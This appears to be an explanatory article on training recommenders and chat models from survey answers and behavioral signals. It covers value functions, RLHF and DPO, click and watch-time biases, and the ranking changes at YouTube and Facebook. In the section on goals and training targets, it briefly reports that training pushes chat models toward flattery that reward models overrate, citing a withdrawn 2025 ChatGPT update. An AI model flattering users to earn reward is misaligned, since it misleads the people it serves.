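# Survey responses and behavioral signals as training feedback for recommenders and language models

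## What does it mean to learn from what users say or from what they do?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as the videos on a YouTube homepage or the posts in a Facebook feed. A chat model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a language model that writes replies to a user's messages. Companies tune both with feedback from users. They can ask people what they think, with a survey question or a rating button, or they can record what people do, such as which items they click, how long they watch, and whether they come back the next day.

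What users say often differs from what they do. A viewer may watch a video to the end and then call it a waste of time. A programmer may give a thumbs-up to code that later fails. So a company has to decide how much weight to give each signal, and in a recommender that weight is often a number in a formula.

### How a recommender orders items

A typical large recommender gathers candidates, predicts how the user would react to each one, and sorts them by a score. The social network X (formerly Twitter) publishes code for its For You feed, so its version is unusually easy to follow. In the description that X (2026) released in May, one component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the platform for posts that fit the user's history. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A transformer, the type of neural network that also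 underlies chat models, then estimates the probability of each of fifteen reactions, such as liking the post, replying to it, lingering on it, muting its author or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. By August 2026, the system made about sixty predictions per post and considered a few thousand candidates for every 35 posts shown, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code X released that month.

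The formula that turns predictions into a score is the value function. Here is a small one for a video platform:

score = w1 · p(click) + w2 · (expected minutes watched) + w3 · p(satisfied)

The term p(click) is the predicted probability that the user clicks, and p(satisfied) is the predicted probability that the user would answer "satisfied" if the platform asked. Take w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.2, and two invented videos:

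| | Celebrity rumor | Bicycle repair guide |
|---|---|---|
| p(click) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Expected minutes watched | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| p(satisfied) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Score with w3 = 0 | 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 | 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 |
| Score with w3 = 1 | 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10 | 0.45 + 0.80 = 1.25 |

Changing only the weight on satisfaction, w3, changes which video this viewer sees first. The rumor ranks first when w3 is zero, and the repair guide ranks first once w3 passes 0.625.

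Real value functions have more terms. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the usual score as a combination of predicted reactions and other signals, such as the credibility of a source. *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) gives an example from online shopping, where the score combines predicted clicks and purchases with a term for how well a product matches the search query.

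In most cases, people choose the weights. *SurvEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating rankings, still uses weights that its engineers specify by hand. The best public account of industry practice is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Platforms would like to find the weights that maximize long-term retention (whether users keep coming back), but the participants knew of no agreed method. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a platform can try only a few combinations. Using past data is easier, but users who comment a lot differ from users who don't in ways that nobody can fully correct for.

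X's weights are easy to misread. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights in the August release as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not a count of past actions, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.025 and the report term subtracts about 0.012. The weights also change. By December a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the latest code by a user named Mick.

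### How a chat model learns from preferences

A chat model composes each reply instead of sorting finished items, so feedback has to change the model itself. The standard method is preference training, and its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores replies. Finally, they optimize the language model to write replies that score well.

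The preferences usually come in pairs: someone reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model has to turn many such choices into a single number per reply. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies. With equal rewards, each reply has a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of one point gives the higher-scored reply a probability of 73%, and a gap of three points gives it 95%. The usual training loss, which *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets out, is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the reward model puts A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The larger loss leads to a stronger correction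 of the scores. A single reward has no meaning by itself, because the probabilities depend only on the gap between rewards and would not change if every reward rose by ten points.

In the reinforcement learning step, the chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with:

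maximize (average reward) − β · (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that difference. Without the penalty, the model could start producing odd text that scores well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The maximization above has an exact solution, in which the reward of a reply equals β · log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both replies in a pair, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. The resulting loss contains only the two models' probabilities for the two replies, so developers can train the chat model directly on the pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced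 the method, reported results at least as good as those of existing RLHF algorithms, with almost no tuning. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou now uses a version of DPO to train its recommender's ranking on survey answers.

Neither route makes the preferences more reliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that preference labels are judgments people make under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeler may reward a confident reply that is wrong. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now also train on the result of that check. They use preferences mainly for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and style.

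### Three kinds of feedback

It seems more useful to separate feedback into three kinds than into the two that textbooks usually use. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) counts ratings, likes and reviews as explicit signals, because users express an opinion through them, and clicks, views and purchases as implicit ones. This split is reasonable, but it groups survey answers with likes, which come about very differently.

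In an item survey, the platform asks a sample of users a short question about one item. Kuaishou, for example, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. The question appears only after the viewer has watched seven seconds or half the video. A volunteered rating is a judgment users give on their own initiative, such as a star rating, a like or a thumbs-up. A behavioral signal is anything a company infers from what users do, such as a click, viewing time or an accepted code suggestion.

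| | Item survey | Volunteered rating | Behavioral signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The platform | The user | Neither; the platform records normal use |
| What the platform asks | A specific question about one item | Little or nothing beyond a thumb, heart or stars | Nothing |
| Cost to the user | An interruption and a tap | A tap | None |
| Amount of data | Tiny | Small, and uneven across users | Almost every view or message |

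Surveys produce far less data than behavior does. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5% of video views and that users respond less than 2% of the time, which yields fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Asking more often would interrupt users more, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier evidence that frequent requests for feedback lower satisfaction.

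Rating buttons don't interrupt users, but few people press them. In a study of a chat assistant for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 0.6% of turns. *UXBench* (2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, compared with 10,337 cases in which users repeated a request. Repeating a request is behavior that a company can observe without asking users for anything, but it is harder to interpret than a rating. The user may have been unhappy with the reply, or may just have wanted another one.

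The advantage of a survey is that the platform decides whom to ask. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small share of users and items accounts for most engagement (users' measured actions on items, such as clicks, comments and viewing time), while a survey can reach a random sample of users and views. People still choose whether to answer, so the responses are not a random sample, but a survey has one fewer selection step than a rating button, which records only the people who chose to press it. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) warns that passive feedback buttons collect less feedback and may skew it toward very positive and very negative opinions.

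A like falls between a survey answer and a click. It expresses an opinion, as a survey answer does, and Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) argue in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that it is better evidence than a click that the user values the item. But like a click, it comes whenever a user happens to act, and it doesn't answer a specific question. Someone who likes a photo of a singer at the Grammys may like the singer, the ceremony or the dress. Cunningham and colleagues class likes as engagement, partly because other users can see them, which makes a like also a message to the person who posted. A thumbs-up in a chat assistant usually has no such audience, so it is closer to a survey answer. But users still choose whether to give one, and it doesn't specify what they are judging.

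### Goals, launch tests and training targets

When people say that a platform "optimizes for" clicks or satisfaction, they can mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels. The highest level is company goals, such as daily active users or revenue. The second is team goals, which the company measures over six to twelve months. The third is the measures used to decide whether to launch a single change, usually after a test of one or two weeks. The lowest is the predictions inside the value function, which order the items on every visit.

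The same survey question could be used at any of these levels, but the requirements would differ. A few thousand answers may well be enough to track average satisfaction as a company goal. The platform needs much more to rank videos by satisfaction, because it must have an estimate for every user and every candidate video, including the vast majority that nobody has answered a question about. YouTube, for instance, trains a model on the answers it gets and uses it to predict how everyone else would answer. For a chat model, the equivalent at the bottom level is the reward model's score, which training pushes up.

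Companies base launch decisions on A/B tests, in which they give a changed system to a random group of users and compare them with the rest. Because the group is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. To measure longer-term effects, companies also withhold a set of changes from a holdout group for months or years and track how that group diverges from everyone else.

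Short and long experiments can produce opposite results. YouTube once lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. After three weeks watch time was down 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook did roughly the reverse and ranked a random group's feed with fewer quality terms, leaving out some that counted against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (posts shown to them), but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues collected both cases from public accounts. In each case, a two-week launch test would probably have favored the worse feed.

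Longer tests don't solve everything, though, because optimizing a proxy can weaken its relationship to what it was meant to measure. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) offers a simple model in which the predicted chance of a click depends on how much the user would value the item on reflection, a bias toward clicking that kind of item, random prediction error, and the producer's efforts to attract clicks. Clicks and value may go together well enough across ordinary videos, but a recommender shows the videos with the highest scores, and a video can score highly because it is good or because its title promises too much. The harder the system selects on clicks, the more it also selects for bias, error, and producers' efforts to attract clicks. Producers then notice which videos get recommended and make more like them.

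Training pushes a chat model toward whatever the reward model overrates, including flattery, and OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025 for that reason. Using survey answers can cause the same problem. Once p(satisfied) enters the value function, the recommender will favor videos for which the prediction is too high. If a company judged its launches by that same prediction, predicted satisfaction would rise whether or not viewers were any happier, and the company could find out whether they were only by surveying viewers again.

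## What do clicks and viewing time reveal, and where do they mislead?

Most recommenders learn mainly from behavior, which is plentiful and takes no extra effort from users to provide. Ranking by predicted engagement also seems to bring people back. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which platforms removed most of the ranking for some users and showed them the newest posts first.

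### What happens when a platform removes the ranking

Cunningham and colleagues collected the public results on chronological feeds. In 2018 Facebook gave a group of users a semi-chronological feed. After ten days they were spending 3% less time on the site, and their time was still falling when the experiment ended. In a longer study during the 2020 US election, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. In the longest-running case, Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they had about 38% fewer impressions a day than other users. Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) summarizes a seven-week experiment with nearly 5,000 active US users of X, which also found more engagement with the algorithmic feed. Researchers ran it in 2023, though, and Pixel Envy's *The Political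 Effects of Twitter’s Feed Algorithm* points out that the ranking has probably changed a lot since.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of engagement predictions, because the comparison groups had the full production ranking, which includes many other terms, and the "chronological" feeds usually kept some quality filters. Time spent is also a form of engagement, so we would expect ranking by engagement to raise it. More interestingly, several platforms told the workshop that users with chronological feeds also came back less, for months or years, but they published no figures for this.

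A chronological feed isn't cleaner, either. In the 2020 study it increased political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and reduced uncivil content on Facebook, according to the abstract in IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). The ranked feeds already included terms against low-quality posts, which may explain much of the difference. On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher for chronological users. But Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, note that users with ranked timelines see more posts overall, and so more abusive ones. Multiplying the average ratios for posts seen (0.62) and rate of abuse (1.08) suggests that chronological users saw about a third fewer abusive posts.

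All of these tests changed the feed for a small group of readers while publishers kept writing for the ranked feed everyone else saw. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking, notes that the 2020 study therefore couldn't capture how ranking changes what people post. This limitation matters a great deal for Facebook's 2018 experience.

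Some behaviors are also more informative than others. Workshop participants generally found that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, mattered more for long-term retention than quick actions.

### How the count goes wrong

An item's position affects how many clicks it gets. Joachims and colleagues showed this in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) by tracking people's eyes as they used Google. People looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. When the researchers secretly swapped the two, people still favored the top result, apparently because they trusted the search engine's order.

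A common model splits a click into two steps:

P(click) = P(user looks at the item) × P(user clicks, having looked)

Suppose 90% of users look at the top item, 30% look at the sixth, and half the users who look at either item click it. Then 45% of users click the top item and 15% click the sixth, although the two are equally appealing. A recommender that learns from raw clicks will keep the first item on top, where it collects still more clicks. If the platform can estimate how often people look at each position, for instance by shuffling a few results at random, it can divide each item's click rate by that estimate. This correction is incomplete because it doesn't account for the extra trust people place in the top result.

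Joachims and colleagues suggested reading the same data more cautiously. Someone who skips the first two results and clicks the third probably prefers the third to the first two. This gives a comparison between items the user has likely seen, much like the pairs in preference training, and assumes nothing about results further down.

**Misleading titles.** A click comes before the user has seen the item, so it measures the appeal of the title and thumbnail. YouTube's 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system* gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on several videos that seem to show the match but turn out to be someone talking about it in a bedroom, before finding the real footage. A system that counts clicks would record each of these disappointing videos as a success.

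Viewing time avoids that problem but depends on how long the video is. Suppose a viewer watches 12 seconds of a 15-second clip and 60 seconds of a ten-minute lecture. The lecture gets five times as much viewing time, but the viewer has watched 80% of the clip and only 10% of the lecture. Neither measure shows which one the viewer liked more. Ranking by total time is also self-reinforcing, because the platform shows more long videos, which then supply more of the viewing time it learns from.

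Tubefilter (2021) reported that a user asked Cristos Goodrow, who led YouTube's recommendations, whether watching half of a five-minute video is better than watching three minutes of a ten-minute one. Goodrow replied that it depends on which video the viewer is more likely to find satisfying. A recommender can't determine that from viewing time alone.

Researchers have mostly tried to compare watch time among videos of similar length. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-Time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) groups videos by length and predicts where a view would rank within its group. If most people watch 14 seconds of a 15-second clip but only 40 seconds of a ten-minute video, then the viewer above showed less interest than usual in the clip and more than usual in the lecture. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch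 Time* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates how long a person would have kept watching if the video had been longer. Someone who finishes a 15-second clip might have watched another minute, so a completed view sets only a lower limit on interest.

Researchers are still proposing new methods for this problem, including *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) and *DADF* (2026). *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) treats the viewer's preference as a hidden quantity behind the measured behavior. Correcting for length makes viewing time a better measure of attention, but viewers can pay close attention to a video and still regret watching it.

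A user who doesn't click on an item may dislike it, may not have noticed it, or may have got everything they needed from the headline. Training on "no click" as a negative example treats all three cases as dislike. Asking for negative reactions helps only a little, because people give so few. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

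The platform also has no reactions to the items it never showed, which can distort its analysts' conclusions. Suppose quality and clickability are unrelated, and the feed shows only posts that score well on their sum. A post that is weak on one must then be strong on the other to be shown, so the two will seem to conflict among the posts people see. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this kind of inference, but participants thought there was often enough evidence to conclude that the conflict is real, especially for political and health content.

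A small share of users produces most engagement, so a model that gives every view equal weight learns mostly from them. If one person watches 300 videos and nine others watch ten each, that one person supplies 77% of the data. Giving each person equal weight is simple, but it makes the model rely more on people whose ten views are little evidence of their taste. The same imbalance affects launch tests, where total viewing time can rise because a few people watch far more while most watch slightly less.

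### When people do what they would rather not

A platform could correct for all of this and still misread its users. People sometimes eat most of a bowl of potato chips while wishing the host had put it somewhere else. A host who sees the nearly empty bowl and kindly refills it makes things worse for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn this example into a model of a feed. The platform in their model aims only to make users happy, so the problem doesn't come from advertising or greed.

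The user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Three quantities describe the content:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered side, while it is still interested.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered side is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item pulls the impulsive side on to the next one. The paper calls this "moreishness."

A fourth quantity, W, is what the user could have gained by spending the time elsewhere. The considered side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive side, which adds p/(1 − p) items that bring no value and still cost W each. This gives:

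items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected welfare of a visit is negative, the considered side decides not to open the app at all. Here are four feeds with v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.90 | 13 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 6.5 |
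| Much harder to put down | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Both middle feeds lengthen the session from 10 items to 13, but one cuts the user's welfare by more than half and the other raises it by 30%. A platform that sees only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed harder to put down, sessions grow to 15 items at p = 0.83, where the visit is worth nothing to the user. Slightly beyond that point the user deletes the account, even though the platform has seen engagement climb steadily to a high level.

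Moreish content is not always bad, since a gripping video may also be a good one. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 toward 2. Welfare then peaks at about 6.5 when p is 0.55, so the user is better off with a fairly moreish feed than with a bland one. But sessions are longest at p = 0.90, where welfare is again zero.

Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed isn't the best one for the user, the most engaging feed is either more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. When no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximizing engagement works nearly as well as maximizing welfare.

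The model makes strong assumptions. It counts the considered side's preferences as the person's real ones, though someone who enjoys an idle evening of scrolling might object. It treats items as independent draws from a fixed distribution and assumes that past use doesn't change the strength of the pull, so it leaves out habit and addiction. Perhaps least realistically, it assumes that users accurately estimate the value of a visit and stay away when it is negative. The paper also doesn't measure p on an actual platform.

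The model gives a reason to prefer retention to session length, because the considered side decides whether to visit. But retention doesn't show how much users benefit, since a user with a welfare of 0.1 per visit and one with a welfare of 5 both come back. The authors suggest asking people. A platform could check whether reported satisfaction rises or falls with session length, or compare how long people wanted to stay with how long they did. In the table's second row, that comparison would be 10 items against 13. They don't recommend minimizing the difference, since it would also be zero for a person who never visits.

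Field evidence loosely fits the general idea. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but this doesn't establish that they were happier. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. YouTube, however, reports no evidence that "borderline" videos are more engaging on average on its own platform, and notes that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than those that say the Earth is round. Both companies have an interest in how the public sees this, and they were describing different kinds of content.

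### YouTube moves from clicks to viewing time

Until 2012, YouTube chose its recommended videos by the number of clicks they received. It then made viewing time the leading signal, though it still used clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, which announced the switch, compares recommending by clicks to suggesting a TV show because many people flipped past it while channel surfing. Thumbnails and titles could mislead viewers, and the company had found viewing time to be one of the best indicators of engagement.

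When YouTube began ranking videos by viewing time instead of clicks, views immediately fell by 20%. A company that judged the change by views would have reversed it, but YouTube kept it because it thought viewers were getting more value. It later reported that retention had risen in the long run. This is the company's own account, without published data, but the rise is plausible because a video with a misleading title gets almost no credit when viewers click on it and leave within seconds.

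In the announcement, YouTube told creators that it didn't matter whether their videos were one minute or one hour long. That may well be what YouTube wanted, but a one-minute video can earn at most a minute of viewing time per play, so any system that counts minutes has to correct for length somewhere. By 2021 YouTube was also acknowledging that viewers can regret time spent watching. Goodrow admitted in a post to spending late nights on random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube responded by counting viewing time as valuable only when viewers rated the video highly in a survey.

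### Facebook rewards "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook shifted its News Feed from one set of behavioral signals to another. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then the head of News Feed, announced that the feed would favor posts that start conversations, and posts from friends and family over those from publishers. Zuckerberg said that research had linked passive consumption to lower well-being, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

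Facebook had already accepted a loss of this kind. In late 2017 it made changes to show fewer viral videos, which reduced time on the site by about 50 million hours a day, according to Facebook (2018). That was roughly 5% of the total, according to WGBH's *We're spending less time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg says that's great* (2018), and the number of daily users still grew.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe another motive, based on leaked documents, in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, and an employee gave both in an internal training video, adding that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them.

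#### Where the weights came from

Facebook had little more than a month to decide what each interaction was worth. Metz (2021), in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the leaked documents, describes the process. The company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also drew on experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much their authors would post afterwards. The final weights for early 2018 were:

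| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as "significant" if it had at least five distinct words or word fragments. It then multiplied the points by a factor for the users' relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give a slightly different scale, in which some RSVPs earned 30 points.

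Surveys helped to set the weights, but nobody had asked people about the posts, a criticism that Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society made to CNN. A person may value comments from friends and still dislike the argument under a particular news story. The formula had no term for tone, so thirty hostile comments counted as much as 900 likes before the relationship factor was applied, and as much as 270 even between strangers.

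#### What Facebook found

The change worked by the company's main measures, slowing the decline in comments and mostly improving the number of daily users in tests from August 2018. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, while Metz cites a 2019 internal note that lists time spent looking at News Feed among the gains. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, such as videos.

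Survey results were more mixed. In a 2018 test against a holdout group, the number of users who gave the highest satisfaction answer rose by 0.5%. From the wording, this appears to be a relative increase, which would mean a rise from 20% to 20.1% of users, for example. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being compared with a six-month holdout group. Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

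These findings may be compatible. The holdout group read posts by the same publishers as everyone else, so if publishers responded to the new formula with angrier posts, feeds could get worse in both groups, leaving little difference between them.

Publishers probably did respond. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals struggled. One post that mocked white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic from the change, so it was not a neutral source. But a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and then found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. One Polish party's social media team estimated that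 the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. The party was explaining its own conduct, but researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India.

The effects on engagement also varied. By April 2018 the formula was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook had moved 11 countries to a mix with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that there was hardly anywhere the formula still helped increase the number of sessions.

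#### The argument over the angry emoji

Press coverage concentrated on a smaller detail, the weight given to reaction emojis. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted every reaction emoji, including "angry," as five likes. Facebook reasoned that a reaction showed a stronger emotional response than a like, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The magazine Reason objected that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and that people used it about 25 times as often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million.

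This is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook set out to promote anger, but the feed ranks individual posts. A post that made people furious still got five points for each angry reaction, however many hearts other posts received. Facebook later cut "angry" to 1.5 points and, in autumn 2020, to zero. Staff chose between 0 and 0.5 after asking the communications department which would be more "externally defendable."

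#### Fixes and Facebook's defense

The larger dispute was over reshares. The formula boosted a post if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. Early tests suggested that reducing this boost for civic and health content limited false information, and Facebook did so in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further. According to her April memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing but wouldn't launch the change if it came with a "material tradeoff" in meaningful social interactions. Facebook was now using a metric that had begun as a proxy for users' well-being to decide whether to launch a change meant to protect them.

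Facebook rejects much of this story. A spokeswoman told CNN that the formula was not a "sea change," since likes, comments and shares had counted before, and that the company ran three tests before launch. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking from leaked material and argued that rejecting one proposal doesn't mean ignoring the research. That last point is true in general, but he doesn't discuss the formula in his reply. Facebook (2021) said in an engineering post that it weights its predictions according to which actions people describe in surveys as more meaningful and worth their time.

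Lars Backstrom, Facebook's vice president in charge of feed ranking, conceded to the Journal that any optimization will get exploited in some ways, and that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher when it predicted they would get comments and shares.

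## How do platforms stretch a few survey answers over every item?

Kuaishou gets fewer than 100 survey answers per million video views, because it seldom shows the survey and few viewers respond. At Google, people answered about 2% of satisfaction surveys (Christakopoulou, 2020). Yet the recommender has to rank a new set of videos every time someone opens the app, and that person has almost certainly never answered a question about any of them.

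Even finding out whether viewers have become more satisfied takes a huge number of views. Suppose 70% of answers are favorable and a new ranking raises the share to 70.35%, a relative gain of half a percent. The platform needs about 137,000 answers each from viewers with the old ranking and viewers with the new one for that difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. At Kuaishou's rate of answers per view, collecting them takes at least 1.4 billion views per group.

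Platforms usually use a survey prediction model. Engineers train it on the views that got a survey answer, so that it learns to estimate the answer from what the platform knows about the viewer and the video. They then run the model on the views without an answer. Cunningham and colleagues see no difference in principle between this and predicting a like. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used item surveys.

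A platform can run such a model before or after the viewer watches a video. Beforehand, the model can use only the viewer's history, the video's properties and predictions of what the viewer will do, and its output becomes a term in the value function, such as p(satisfied). Afterwards, it can also use what the viewer actually did, such as stopping after ten seconds, which should make its estimate more accurate. That estimate comes too late to order the feed, but the platform can use it as a training target for the recommender or to measure whether a change helped.

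The prediction applies only to the question in the survey. Workshop participants often got quite different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Companies also differ in what they want to find out. YouTube asks for a star rating, Facebook asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests, and TikTok uses its in-feed surveys mainly to limit bad experiences, as *USM* (2024) describes.

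### YouTube counts the time that viewers value

YouTube began using predicted satisfaction in its recommendations in January 2017, according to Arab News. Jim McFadden, an engineer there, had watched a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace and realized that nothing in the company's data recorded how good it was. YouTube was then surveying nearly 10% of its users. Answers could still be very rare relative to views, because someone who watches thousands of videos a year and gets one survey counts toward that 10%. One version of the survey asked people to rate a video they had seen in the past week on a five-step scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst".

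By 2021, YouTube's survey asked viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and asked for the reason if the rating was high or low. YouTube counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. When a viewer hasn't rated a video, YouTube uses a model to predict the rating. It monitors the model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with some survey answers that were kept out of the training data.

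Here is how this could change an ordering, with two invented videos:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 10% | 6% |
| Minutes watched after a click | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of four or five stars | 40% | 90% |
| Expected minutes watched | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.06 × 3 = 0.18 |
| Expected valued minutes | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 | 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.162 |

Video A gets more viewing time, but video B gets more valued time. The prediction doesn't have to be very accurate to rank them correctly, because B stays ahead on valued time as long as its true chance of a high rating is above 44%.

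The cutoff makes a difference only if viewers give enough low ratings. Several workshop participants said it is hard to get anything other than a four or a five on a five-point scale. If almost every video gets one of those ratings, valued viewing time is nearly the same as viewing time. One YouTube survey dealt with this by making most of the options positive: "not good," "good," "very good," "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding."

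A high rating doesn't show that a video is accurate, either. Cristos Goodrow told reporters in 2017 that YouTube would love it if the satisfaction measure pushed down videos claiming the moon landing never happened, but people report satisfaction with all sorts of things. YouTube handles such videos with separate classifiers, which can override the satisfaction score.

YouTube's help page lists satisfaction surveys as one of eight primary signals, including watch history and likes, but gives no weights. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of system in more detail in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*. They worked at Google on a large commercial platform that they don't name, with the same five-point scale and cutoff at four.

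They first checked whether the surveys added any information to the behavioral data. Across more than two million interactions that had survey answers, people who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item. But interactions with nearly the same completion rate had very different ratings, so a system that used only completion would have treated satisfied and dissatisfied viewers alike. Other behaviors might account for some of the difference.

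The team then tested which information best predicted survey answers. Time spent on the item predicted answers less well than the item's identity did, but adding it to the identities of the item and its creator improved the prediction considerably. The viewer's history and context, without any information about the item, predicted answers as well as those three item features together, and combining the viewer and item information worked better still.

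Most answers were favorable, so a model could do well by predicting that everyone is satisfied with everything. To counter this, the team counted each unfavorable answer three to five times in training. They then adjusted the outputs so that the predicted share of satisfied viewers matched the actual share.

The predictions didn't go into a value function. Google used them to train a candidate generator, the component that picks out possible items before the final ranking. It learns by reinforcement learning, so it needs a reward for each past recommendation:

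reward = engagement × predicted chance of satisfaction

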